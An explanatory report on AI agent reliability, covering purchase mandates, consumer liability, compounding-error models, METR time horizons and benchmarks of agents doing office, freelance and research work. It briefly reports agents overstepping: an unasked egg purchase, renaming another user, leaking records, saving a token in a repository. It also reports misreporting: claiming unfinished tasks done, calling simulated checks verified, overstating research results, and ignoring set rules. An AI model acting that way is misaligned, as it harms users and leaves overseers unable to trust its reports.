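2. The user reads and signs the mandate on a screen that runs ordinary software, with no language model involved. The mandate names the agent's digital key and should expire as soon as the task allows.
3. The agent finds an offer, and the merchant sends a signed description of the basket.
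4. The agent signs a "closed mandate" for that basket and presents it together with the user's open one.
5. The merchant checks the basket against the user's conditions, and the company that holds the payment details does the same for the payment. If either check fails, the purchase stops.
6. The agent gets signed receipts, which can later serve as evidence.

If the user is present, they sign for the final basket directly. The rules also forbid an agent from presenting another open mandate unless the previous one was rejected, which is meant to stop it from buying twice on one authorisation.

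AP2 would have protected Fowler better than a token, but only if the shop required a purchase mandate. He had asked only for a search, so he would have had no mandate to sign. Operator used Instacart's website as a person would and paid with a saved card, so it would have bypassed both schemes. A mandate also doesn't prevent a silly purchase that meets its conditions. A limit of $40 for a dozen eggs would have allowed the $31.43 order.

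### Who bears the loss

A signed record helps establish what happened, but somebody still has to decide who pays. The AP2 specification treats the details of dispute resolution as out of scope. PayPal, which supports the protocol, wants accountability to rest with "real-world entities such as the user, merchant or the issuer", not with the agent. Excluding the agent is reasonable, since it has no money of its own. But PayPal's examples omit the company that built the agent, and in Fowler's case that company admitted the fault.

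Existing consumer law covers some purchases made by AI agents, so Anthropic slightly overstated the gap when it wrote after Project Deal that legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet". In the United States, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use of a credit card. But a charge counts as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, and a shopper who logs an agent in to an account with a saved card has arguably given it that authority, so a bank could treat the eggs as Fowler's own purchase.

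Shoppers in the EU and the UK can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, so they don't need to prove that the agent made a mistake. Exceptions include goods that spoil quickly and hotel bookings for fixed dates, both of which people might well ask an agent to buy. US federal law has no general equivalent for online orders, so shoppers there mostly depend on the seller's returns policy.

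### Two hundred purchases a year

Suppose an agent makes 200 purchases a year for a household and gets 1% of them wrong, and each mistake costs $60 on average. The household can expect two mistakes and a loss of $120 a year. The chance of at least one mistake in a year is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

How much a spending cap saves depends on how the losses are spread. If every mistake costs $60, a cap of $100 per purchase saves nothing. If nine mistakes in ten are useless purchases costing $30 and the tenth costs $330, the average is still $60, but the cap blocks the $330 purchase. Suppose also that the household can return three-quarters of its mistaken purchases, paying $8 in postage each time.

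| Protection | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|
| None | $120 |
| $100 cap on each purchase | $54 |
| Right of return | $42 |
| Both | $24 |

Returns help only if somebody notices the mistake in time. If the household catches half of the mistakes, the loss with both protections rises from $24 to about $39. The cap also creates extra work, since a person must approve every legitimate purchase above $100.

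The household could instead approve all 200 purchases itself. At half a minute each, this would take 100 minutes and save at most $120, or $72 an hour. That is worth doing for many people if they read each request, but the evidence on approval fatigue suggests that many would not read them all.

A 1% failure rate may be realistic for the best models. The top three in the Agent Money Benchmark failed one task in 80, or 1.25%, on tasks that were full of traps. But across all twelve models, 12% of payment runs included a payment or budget error. The household's choice of model could therefore matter as much as the cap.

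### Agent shopping in late 2026

Consumers have been slow to let agents complete purchases. One large assistant scaled back its in-chat checkout in March 2026 and sent buyers to merchants' own checkout pages instead, according to *Get In, Decide, Prove*. Shimizu and colleagues describe the uptake of in-chat checkouts as limited so far. The payment system is arguably more ready for agent purchases than consumers are, since the card networks have adopted rules for them.

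Agents already buy data and online services without asking, in very small amounts. Srivastava and Paul (2026), in *Agentic Commerce Bench*, found a median of $0.007 in records of 1,068 such payments. A human review costs 143 times as much as a payment of that size, so requiring approval makes no economic sense. Identity checks are not enough either, because a genuine seller can deliver a genuine service and still overcharge. Srivastava and Paul, who work for a company in this business, also tested automatic fraud detection on twenty kinds of fraud. When the detector was set to flag about 6.5% of honest payments, it did no better than chance on eight of the twenty.

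## From March 2025: the argument that small errors compound

In 2025, two people who build AI systems argued that agents could not yet handle long tasks because small errors compound. If each step of a 200-step job has a 1% chance of error and every step must be right, the job will fail 87% of the time. The same error rate does less harm when a household's shopping agent makes 200 separate purchases a year, because each mistake spoils only one order.

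Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued at a Google event in March 2025 that small errors compound when an AI agent works through many steps. With a 1% error rate over 5,000 planned steps, he said, "that 1% compounds like compound interest", and the chance of a correct answer at the end is "random". Lazzaro (2025) reported the remark in *Some AI agent customers say reality doesn't match the hype*, alongside a survey of more than 40 customers of agent suppliers, nearly half of whom named reliability as a concern.

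The systems engineer Utkarsh Kanwat, who had worked on more than a dozen production-level systems, made the argument more fully in July. Jacobs quotes his calculation in *Software engineer on the real state of AI agents*. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, which Kanwat thought optimistic, it completes five steps 77% of the time, ten steps about 60% of the time and twenty steps 36% of the time.

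### Multiplying the steps

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, and an error on one step doesn't change the chance of an error on another. If the task has n steps and all of them must go right, the agent completes it with probability pⁿ.

| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps | Steps until success falls below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 |
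| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 693 |

Taken literally, Hassabis's numbers give odds far worse than "random". The chance of completing 5,000 steps without an error is 0.99⁵⁰⁰⁰, which is less than one in a billion billion. To finish all 5,000 steps half the time, an agent could make only one error in about 7,200 steps on average.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) drew a more hopeful conclusion from the formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They rearranged it to show that an agent can complete ln(s)/ln(p) steps with a given chance of success s. This number grows very fast as p approaches 1. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% would hardly change the score on a test of single steps, but it makes the longest task an agent can finish half the time ten times longer.

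Kanwat wrote that compounding "isn't a model capability problem". That is true of the multiplication, but p, the success rate per step, does measure capability, so his figures apply only while p stays near 95%. His standard for production systems, at least 99.9% reliability, is harder to meet. A 20-step task meets it only if each step fails no more than about once in 20,000 attempts, a thousandth of the 5% error rate he started from.

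### Equal steps, independent errors, no repair

The formula makes three assumptions, and real tasks break all of them.

The argument assumes that every step is equally hard. In the shop with the test records, listing the databases is easy, but deciding whether Ms Testa is a real customer is hard. If most of the risk comes from one step, adding twenty easy ones barely changes the chance of failure.

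The argument also assumes that errors are independent. An agent that confuses the live database with the test copy on its second step will probably get every later step wrong for the same reason. Suppose an agent gets 5% of its steps wrong, but makes all its errors in one run out of twenty, where every step is wrong. It then completes 95% of its 20-step tasks, compared with 36% if the same number of errors were scattered at random, but the failed run does more damage than a run with only a few errors.

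The argument's most important assumption is that every error is fatal. Suppose an agent errs on 5% of its steps but repairs nine in ten of those errors. Its effective error rate is then 0.5%, so it completes a 20-step task about 90% of the time (0.995²⁰). It completes a 100-step task 61% of the time, compared with 0.6% without repair.

Kanwat's own agent for managing servers and software releases relies on this. It works in three to five steps, each of which somebody can check separately, with a rollback point and a human confirmation. If such checks caught every error and the agent could always retry from the last good state, a task of twenty steps, each with a 95% chance of success, would eventually succeed, after about 21 step attempts on average. His arithmetic is therefore an argument against long chains of unchecked steps, not against long tasks in general.

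How much an agent can repair depends partly on its permissions. Suppose two of the twenty steps delete records with no backup, so errors there can't be repaired. If the agent repairs nine in ten errors on the other eighteen steps, the task succeeds 82% of the time, and the two deletions account for slightly more than half the risk. Requiring approval would reduce the risk much more at either deletion than at any other step.

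### Ord's half-life

Testing the argument on real agents required a way to measure the length of a task, which Kwa, West and colleagues at METR provided in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI agents. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people, not the agent. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes, and the horizon of the leading models had been doubling about every seven months.

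Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, asked what such a number meant, and why an agent that can do an eight-hour task can't do a sixteen-hour task by doing two eight-hour tasks in a row. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he answered using survival analysis, the study of how long things last before they fail. It uses the hazard rate, which here is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given success so far. If the hazard rate is constant, an agent's success rate decays with task length as a radioactive substance decays with time, and the time horizon is its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would then have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

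This is pⁿ again, with minutes of human working time in place of steps. It has the advantage that nobody has to decide what counts as a step. It also predicts how far the horizon shrinks when a job demands more reliability:

- at 80% success, to about a third of the 50% horizon
- at 90%, to about a seventh
- at 99%, to about a seventieth
- for each further nine, to a tenth of the length before.

Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is within the margin of error of METR's estimate of 15 minutes. Ord judged that his simple curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more adjustable parameter. He inferred that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents were "not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes". He presented this as suggestive and had not yet run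 a formal statistical comparison.

People's success rate fell more slowly than the curve. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would give them about a 6% success rate at twelve hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. People may be better at correcting their errors. But Ord pointed out that the chart pooled people of different abilities, and an average of several decay curves falls more slowly than a single one. The same effect could arise for agents if some tasks are harder per minute than others.

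*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, an essay replying to Ord, proposes a different reason why agents fail more often at longer tasks. A longer task is more likely to include a very hard subtask, and in the essay's model the hardest subtask determines whether the agent succeeds. The chance of success is then a/(a + t), where a is the agent's horizon and t is the length of the task. This formula gives 33% at twice the horizon, compared with Ord's 25%. At a quarter of the horizon it gives 80%, almost exactly what METR measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

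The two models lead to different advice. If errors accumulate evenly, checks at regular intervals should help. If one hard subtask decides the outcome, regular checks on the easy parts achieve little, and the supervisor needs to know where the hard part is. Both models are incomplete by the essay's own account: Ord's leaves out recovery from small errors, and the essay's leaves out failures on the easier subtasks. Ord replied that he saw the constant hazard as a null hypothesis and expected a better model to beat it.

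### Errors that lead to more errors

In a September 2025 study, Sinha and colleagues tested whether p stays constant while an agent works. They gave language models a list of five-letter words, each with a whole number attached. On each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The models needed no outside knowledge and no plan of their own, so any failure was in carrying out simple instructions repeatedly.

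All but the smallest models had near-perfect accuracy on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy over the whole run within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. These models did worse than compounding alone would predict because their accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns so that it contained a chosen share of wrong answers. Even with a flawless record, accuracy was somewhat lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text lowered accuracy by itself. Accuracy fell further as the researchers planted more errors, including in larger models. They suggest this happens because language models learn to continue a text in the way it has been going, and a text full of errors tends to continue with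 more errors.

Models that write out their reasoning before they answer did not have this problem. In a harder version, which required many steps in one turn, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps without reasoning, while its reasoning counterpart R1 completed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. Keeping a running total is a very narrow test, with no tools and no unexpected events. But the same paper reported both the worst compounding and the remedy for it, which shows how fast an argument from a fixed error rate can go out of date.

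### A hazard rate that falls

Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard in February 2026. Gus Hamilton had refitted METR's data the month before with a Weibull curve, which has a second parameter, k, for whether the hazard changes. With T as the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

0.5^((t/T)^k).

When k is 1, this is Ord's original model. When k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has got through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model. It was about 0.6 for most agents and about 0.37 for people.

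| Length of task | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

The revision made agents look better on tasks beyond their horizon and worse on tasks well within it. The second change is bad news for anyone deciding whether an agent can safely have write access for a short job. Hamilton also found that k had changed little over several years of better models. Newer models had a lower hazard at every point in a task, but it fell in much the same way. Claude Opus 4.5 puzzled Ord. Its 50% horizon was excellent and its 80% horizon only average, which should have meant a lower k, but its fitted k was similar to other agents'. He tentatively attributed this to noise in a small amount of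 data.

The fit uses success rates on short and long tasks, without data on when a run went wrong, so it does not show that agents get better at a task as they work on it. A mix of easier and harder tasks in one suite would produce the same pattern, for the reason Ord gave in 2025.

Errors in timing the tasks can also make the hazard appear to fall. In a March note on its assumptions, METR (2026) expected such errors to lower its 80% horizons and, for the most capable models, raise its 50% horizons. Both effects widen the gap between the two horizons, which lowers the fitted k. A falling hazard across METR's tasks is therefore compatible with error rates that rise within a single run, as Sinha and colleagues observed.

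### Contamination and failed recovery

Two papers from November 2026 study errors within individual runs. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) measured the harm from errors that change only the text the model reads. They tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent finds and moves objects. In ordinary runs, the model succeeded 40.1% of the time when its history contained no failed actions, and 6.7% of the time when failed actions and the resulting error messages made up at least 40% of the text. But hard tasks cause more errors and are also harder to finish, so this comparison can't establish whether the errors in the history lowered the success rate.

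The researchers therefore paused runs partway through and added one, two or three failed actions to the history. They did not change the household or the number of moves the agent had left. One added failure lowered the success rate by 4 to 5 percentage points, and three lowered it by 8 to 9. Neutral text of the same length also lowered the success rate, so the failures themselves accounted for 1.9 to 3.8 points of the drop.

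These errors do depend on one another, but the effect is modest and comes from a small model in one setting. Developers can also reduce it. When the researchers deleted the most recent failed action from a history, success rose by 2.0 to 2.5 points. Training that rewarded valid tool calls as well as finished tasks raised the same model's success in ALFWorld from 31.2% to 41.2%. Rewarding only finished tasks had not helped.

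Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied recovery from errors in 95 failed runs of older multi-agent systems, mostly working on research questions. A Claude model read each run in full and traced the failure to its origin. The original error occurred at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 74 runs, the agents kept the error and built on it.

In 68 of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run ended, but agents acted on it in only seven. In one case, an agent assigned to verify the results noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. In 29 runs, an agent or a checking tool flagged a problem, but no response fully removed the error. Agents commonly replanned the next action but kept the mistaken belief behind the last one.

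The sample contains only failed runs and excludes any in which an agent caught its mistake and finished the job, so these figures do not show that agents rarely recover. Some of the failed runs include an earlier error that the agents had repaired. No person has yet checked a sample of the Claude model's annotations, but in the runs that already had human labels, the step it marked as the origin was within one step of the human label 59% of the time.

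The paper does show a weakness in rollback as a safeguard. Restoring the agent's state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated it. A separate checker that read the evidence the agents ignored could have caught 74% of the failures. That figure is a judgement from the records, since nobody reran the agents with such a checker.

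### What a 27-hour horizon implies

The horizon kept growing while researchers argued about the shape of the curve. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about twelve hours in early 2026, up from about five for Opus 4.5, which was released two and a half months earlier. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by Cotra (2026) of METR, revisits her January forecast that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By March she considered her forecasts for software much too conservative.

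In November, Kinniment and colleagues tested public models on a suite with new and harder tasks. They reported horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The 27-hour figure is close to Cotra's original forecast, although the change of tasks makes that comparison rough.

An agent with a 27-hour horizon still fails half the time on 27-hour tasks. The three models give quite different results for anyone who needs a higher success rate.

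| Success required | Constant hazard | Hardest subtask decides | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 6.8 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 3 hours | 70 minutes |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 16 minutes | 84 seconds |

For a constant hazard, the 99% figure is 27 hours multiplied by a fraction, ln(0.99)/ln(0.5), which is about 1/69. For the Weibull curve, that fraction is raised to the power 1/0.6, which makes it about 1/1,160.

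The 84-second figure is not a reliable estimate. The value of k comes from models no newer than Opus 4.5, and nobody has established that it holds for the models of November 2026. The same formula also implies that a person with a 27-hour horizon and a k of 0.37 would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about one second, but skilled engineers plainly do better than that. The curve probably exaggerates failure on very short tasks, for agents as well as people.

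According to Ord, METR's own log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull. It also makes the 99% horizon about twenty times longer, a ratio that would turn 84 seconds into 28 minutes. Leaving the data aside, Ord finds the Weibull slightly more plausible, but he calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

The 27-hour figure is also uncertain. When METR (2026) revised its suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results under different assumptions about human times. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%, so on this evidence the rapid growth is well established. But a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction,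 which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

### The horizon on real work

METR's headline figures cover tasks whose results software can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, describes weaker results on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

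Results from inside OpenAI are also lower than the headline horizon. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looked at how coding agents affect the company's own research. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs finished models. By a 50% success standard, the agents' horizon on this work was a few hours at most.

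The gap at higher reliability may be wider. Figures from Naam, who argues that METR's chart misleads, imply that the 80% horizon inside OpenAI was about 12 minutes around the start of September. If that is right, success fell from 80% at 12 minutes to a little under half at two to four hours. This decline is more gradual than any of the three models would give, and there are many more failures on short tasks.

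The 12-minute figure, however, is an outsider's estimate. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the tasks may have been impossible, which would lower success rates at every task length, no matter how good the agent was. Real work also tends to be messier than a benchmark, as the workplace tests of 2025 and 2026 showed.

### Which version of the argument survives

The strong version of the argument, that compounding errors rule out long tasks, has proved wrong. Suppose a 27-hour task takes an agent 1,000 steps. To finish it half the time, the agent can leave only about one fatal error uncorrected in every 1,400 steps. At the 95% per-step success rate that Kanwat considered optimistic, it would essentially never finish. Either agents have become much more accurate at each step or they repair most of their errors. Probably both are true, but METR's results do not show how much each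 contributes.

The weaker version, that agents are highly reliable only on tasks far shorter than the headline horizon, is still open. For an agent with a 27-hour horizon, all three models in the table put the 99% horizon below half an hour, but not all of them put it well below. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks and listed as an open problem whether any general theory can predict reliability on them.

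More testing could narrow the disagreement. On a 23-minute task, the constant hazard predicts about one failure in 100 and the Weibull curve predicts about five. A few hundred separate, fault-free tasks of that length would be enough to tell these apart. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the suite in use before November as "over a hundred" software tasks of all lengths, which is too few. Such a test would still count leaving a file unwritten and deleting a customer's account as equal failures.

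If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months and the curve keeps its shape, agents should reach 99% success on today's 27-hour tasks in just under two years under a constant hazard, or in about three years under the Weibull. In 2025, when horizons were doubling every seven months, Ord estimated the corresponding delay at about four years. Until then, a company that lets an agent work alone for a day on its production system relies on checks, backups and narrow permissions to catch the agent's mistakes.

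## 2025 and 2026: tests in which agents failed at real work

Critics of AI agents often cited a failure rate of 70% in 2025. Marcus used it that summer in his essay on disappointing agents, taking it from a Futurism article that called the rate "absolutely painful". The figure comes from tests in a simulated office, described in *TheAgentCompany* (2024) by Xu, Song and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University.

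### An invented software company

The test is set in a fictional software startup. An agent works in a sandbox with a browser, a code editor and a terminal, and uses the company's internal sites for code, documents, planning and chat. Language models play the agent's colleagues, and the agent has to ask them for some of the information it needs. The 175 tasks come from software development, project management, finance, personnel and administration. Each task has several checkpoints that earn points, and a short program usually checks whether the agent reached them. The headline score counts a task only if the agent passed every checkpoint.

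The best agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks, averaging 27 steps and $4.20 per task. GPT-4o completed 8.6%. Gemini got 39.3% on a second score that gives equal weight to checkpoint points and full completion. Based on the two scores, it earned about 48% of all the points but only about a quarter of the points on tasks it failed, so most of its failed attempts were probably not close to complete.

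The agents made some mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. Several runs stopped at a welcome message that could be closed with one click. One agent asked a colleague whom to meet next, got a name, and declared the task finished without contacting the person named. Another couldn't find the right person on the chat system, so it changed a different user's name to that person's. The agents did better at programming than at administration or finance, which most people would find easier. Xu and colleagues suspect that training data explains this, since code is public and companies' paperwork mostly isn't.

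Marcus slightly understated the result when he wrote that the test showed failure rates of 70% "on some tasks". The best agent failed 70% of all the tasks, and the others did worse. But Xu and colleagues drew a milder conclusion than Marcus did. They called the picture "nuanced" because agents could already do many of the simpler tasks alone, and they warned against using the test to predict whether a whole job would disappear. They also could not afford to test people, so nobody knows what an office worker would have scored.

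Researchers have thought well of the simulated office. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) based its own test on it because it was closer to real applications than other benchmarks were. The 30% score belongs to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from early 2025, so it doesn't show how well the agents of late 2026 perform.

### Customer records and account books

In *CRMArena-Pro*, Salesforce researchers Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) tested agents on a copy of the company's customer-management software filled with made-up data. The data covered two fictional companies, one selling to businesses and one to consumers, with about 84,000 records between them. The 19 kinds of task included sending a service case to the right queue and finding invalid product combinations in a sales quote. The test has 100 questions of each kind per company and 480 more on confidentiality, for a total of 4,280. Most answers had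 to match the correct record exactly.

Leading agents succeeded about 58% of the time when the request contained everything they needed. Success fell to about 35% when a simulated user gave out the details gradually and the agent had to ask for the rest. Results also varied widely by task, and the best agents exceeded 83% on tasks that involved following a set workflow.

The confidentiality results matter more for permissions. The agents almost never refused when asked for another customer's phone number or the company's unpublished pricing rules. Telling them to protect such information helped, but often made them worse at ordinary tasks. Their only two tools searched and fetched data, so they could leak records but not damage them. An agent that got better at finding records without getting better at refusing would leak more, even as its task score rose.

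These results are also old, since they come from models such as o1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o judged whether the agents had refused.

Penrose Labs, a small research team in New York, tested models on real accounts. Its AccountingBench gave them a year of financial data from a software company with millions of dollars in revenue. Each month the model had to close the books, which means settling the balance of every account, and Penrose compared the balances with a certified accountant's. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* quotes the main finding that after the first month the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's.

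The errors then grew as the year went on. Marcus expected this result to be typical of agents. Each month opens with the previous month's closing balances, so if the model records a payment under the wrong account in January, the error stays in the books until somebody finds it. The good first month may be the most worrying part, because it gives the owner a reason to stop checking. But the test covers a single company, so it can't show how often errors build up like this or how large they get.

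Marcus conceded that Penrose ran the test before ChatGPT agent came out, though he doubted that the newer product would do much better. A later accounting test had higher scores. In 2026, DualEntry, which sells AI accounting software, tried 19 models on 101 workflows, according to its finance chief, Chun. Claude Opus 4.7 got 79.2% right, compared with 39.8% for the much older GPT-4. Typical workflows were classifying a transaction or reconciling a bank statement. Success at these doesn't show that a model can keep linked books accurate over a year, which is what Penrose tested.

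### Freelance projects

Agents scored lowest on paid freelance work. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, ran the study. The projects included architecture, animation, product design, audio and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

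The agent received the client's brief and files and had to produce the finished work. Three people compared it with the professional's version and decided by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The standard is demanding, since a second competent freelancer would probably not match the first on every project. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, met it on 2.5% of projects.

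Judges found about 46% of the agents' submissions to be of poor quality, 36% incomplete and 18% corrupted or unusable, with some overlap. Failures included a video that lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. Agents did best at audio editing, logos, reports and simple web graphics.

The Center for AI Safety has since published much higher scores. The percentages correspond to whole numbers of projects out of 240:

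| Agent or model | Accepted | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (best in October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Fable 5's score was first reported as 16.1%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the judges had assessed only 218 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. If it had failed all the remaining projects, it would still have scored 14.6%.

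Part of the rise since 2025 comes from better test conditions. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the newer models had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised each draft as a client would. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 also had these advantages, so the doubling from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 is mostly due to the model itself, though Fable 5 had a budget three times larger, mainly because it costs more to run.

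The Center also checked whether agents failed more often on longer freelance projects. The argument about compounding errors implies that they would, and METR's time horizons are based on the same assumption. But success stayed level or rose slightly on projects that had taken professionals more hours. Models took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled musician does quickly.

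People still have to judge the work. When the Center tried an AI judge tuned on older models, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, nearly three times the share that human judges accepted. One of GPT-5.5's submissions included an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed and had no surface textures. A judge has to open the design file in the right program to catch this, and agents are still weak at using such software.

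### Research without a published answer

The harder tests of 2026 gave agents problems whose answers they could not look up. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect a change in the character of the data given to a certain kind of model. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for its own model calls and separate credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's work as conference reviewers would.

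The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the results. People stepped in only to patch a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven expert collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

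Both papers failed anyway, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The original authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own. But the agents tested those ideas on small or artificial data, dropped them when the results were weak, and settled for a negative finding. On the persona question, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but committed after five. An AI reviewer set up to criticise the drafts never accepted one, and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats, and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

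The agents also acknowledged rules about exploration time early in the run and later ignored them. Both papers broke the nine-page limit, which alone would have led NeurIPS to reject them. Ignoring instructions does little harm in a research paper, but on a production system it is one more reason for technical limits.

Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had answered the same question in their own way. Some of the study's leaders are also known to doubt that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway process, and they disclose this. The researchers did repeat the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, and they saw most of the same failures. They could not test Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research.

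Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, scored its test numerically instead of using graders. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the task, which was to invent a way of training AI that worked as well as a recent human method the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. After experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Fable 5 achieved 2%. The 2% may understate what Fable 5 can do if Epoch AI used the restricted version.

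Both models' write-ups made the results sound better than they were, and the article's subtitle is "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". In Kirgis and colleagues' runs, by contrast, subordinate agents misstated results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to double-check, caught all five before the final draft. That instruction may explain some of the difference.

Two newer models did better in Epoch AI's test, but neither fully solved it. Both had already been exposed to the human method, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it. A test like this stops measuring invention as soon as the answer enters the training data, so each new generation of models needs a problem whose answer it hasn't seen.

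### From a low score to a warning about permissions

Marcus ended his essay by saying that people shouldn't trust agents with their calendars, "let alone your credit cards". That may well have been sound advice in 2025, but using a benchmark score to decide what access an agent should have is harder than it looks.

Some warnings cite scores that soon go out of date. In mid-June 2026, *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* (Dunham, 2026) told readers in human resources that the best agents completed less than 5% of the freelance projects and that the number had "barely moved" since 2025. That matched the scores then in print, but by 6 July *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) was reporting 16.1%. Sceptics aren't the only ones with outdated figures. In November, Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page still described scores as being in the "low single-digit percentages". An old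 score is still relevant to a company that runs the old model, perhaps because it is cheaper, but it isn't evidence about AI agents in general.

Average success is also a poor measure of harm. The United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* reported that agents "fail at 97%" of real remote work, which correctly describes the 2025 result. Mazeika and colleagues themselves described agents as far from capable of such work, though they found newer models steadily improving. But "fail" covers both an empty file and a decent engagement ring with clumsy prongs, and a client who receives either one loses some time and declines to pay.

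Suppose two agents each do 1,000 jobs on the live database of the shop with the test records. The first fails 700 times, always by stopping with an error message. The second fails only 50 times, but in two of those failures it deletes records that have no backup. On a benchmark of average success, the second agent would score 95% and the first 30%, although the first is the safer one to give delete permission. This is why researchers at Princeton later measured reliability separately from accuracy.

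A run can do harm and still count as a success. In one of the research projects that Kirgis and colleagues set up, the agent saved an access token, which works like a password, in the project's code repository. Anyone who could read the repository could have used the token. The engineering still worked, so the run would have passed a test of engineering alone.

These tests are better evidence of the kinds of mistakes agents make than of how often those mistakes would hurt someone, because the agents had little to damage. Researchers reset the simulated office after each run, and the Salesforce agents couldn't write to anything. So a 70% failure rate isn't an estimate of how many live systems an agent would damage, and it doesn't mean that the agent is safe. Renaming the wrong user on the simulated chat system lost the agent a few points, but in a real company, colleagues would have sent messages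 to the wrong person.

### Whether falling failure rates answer the warning

People who expect agents to improve can cite the same tests, since the best score on the freelance projects rose more than sixfold in about eight months. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, presents this as a sign that AI is getting significantly better at automating online work. If the warnings are based on failure rates, and those rates keep falling, the warnings should eventually no longer apply.

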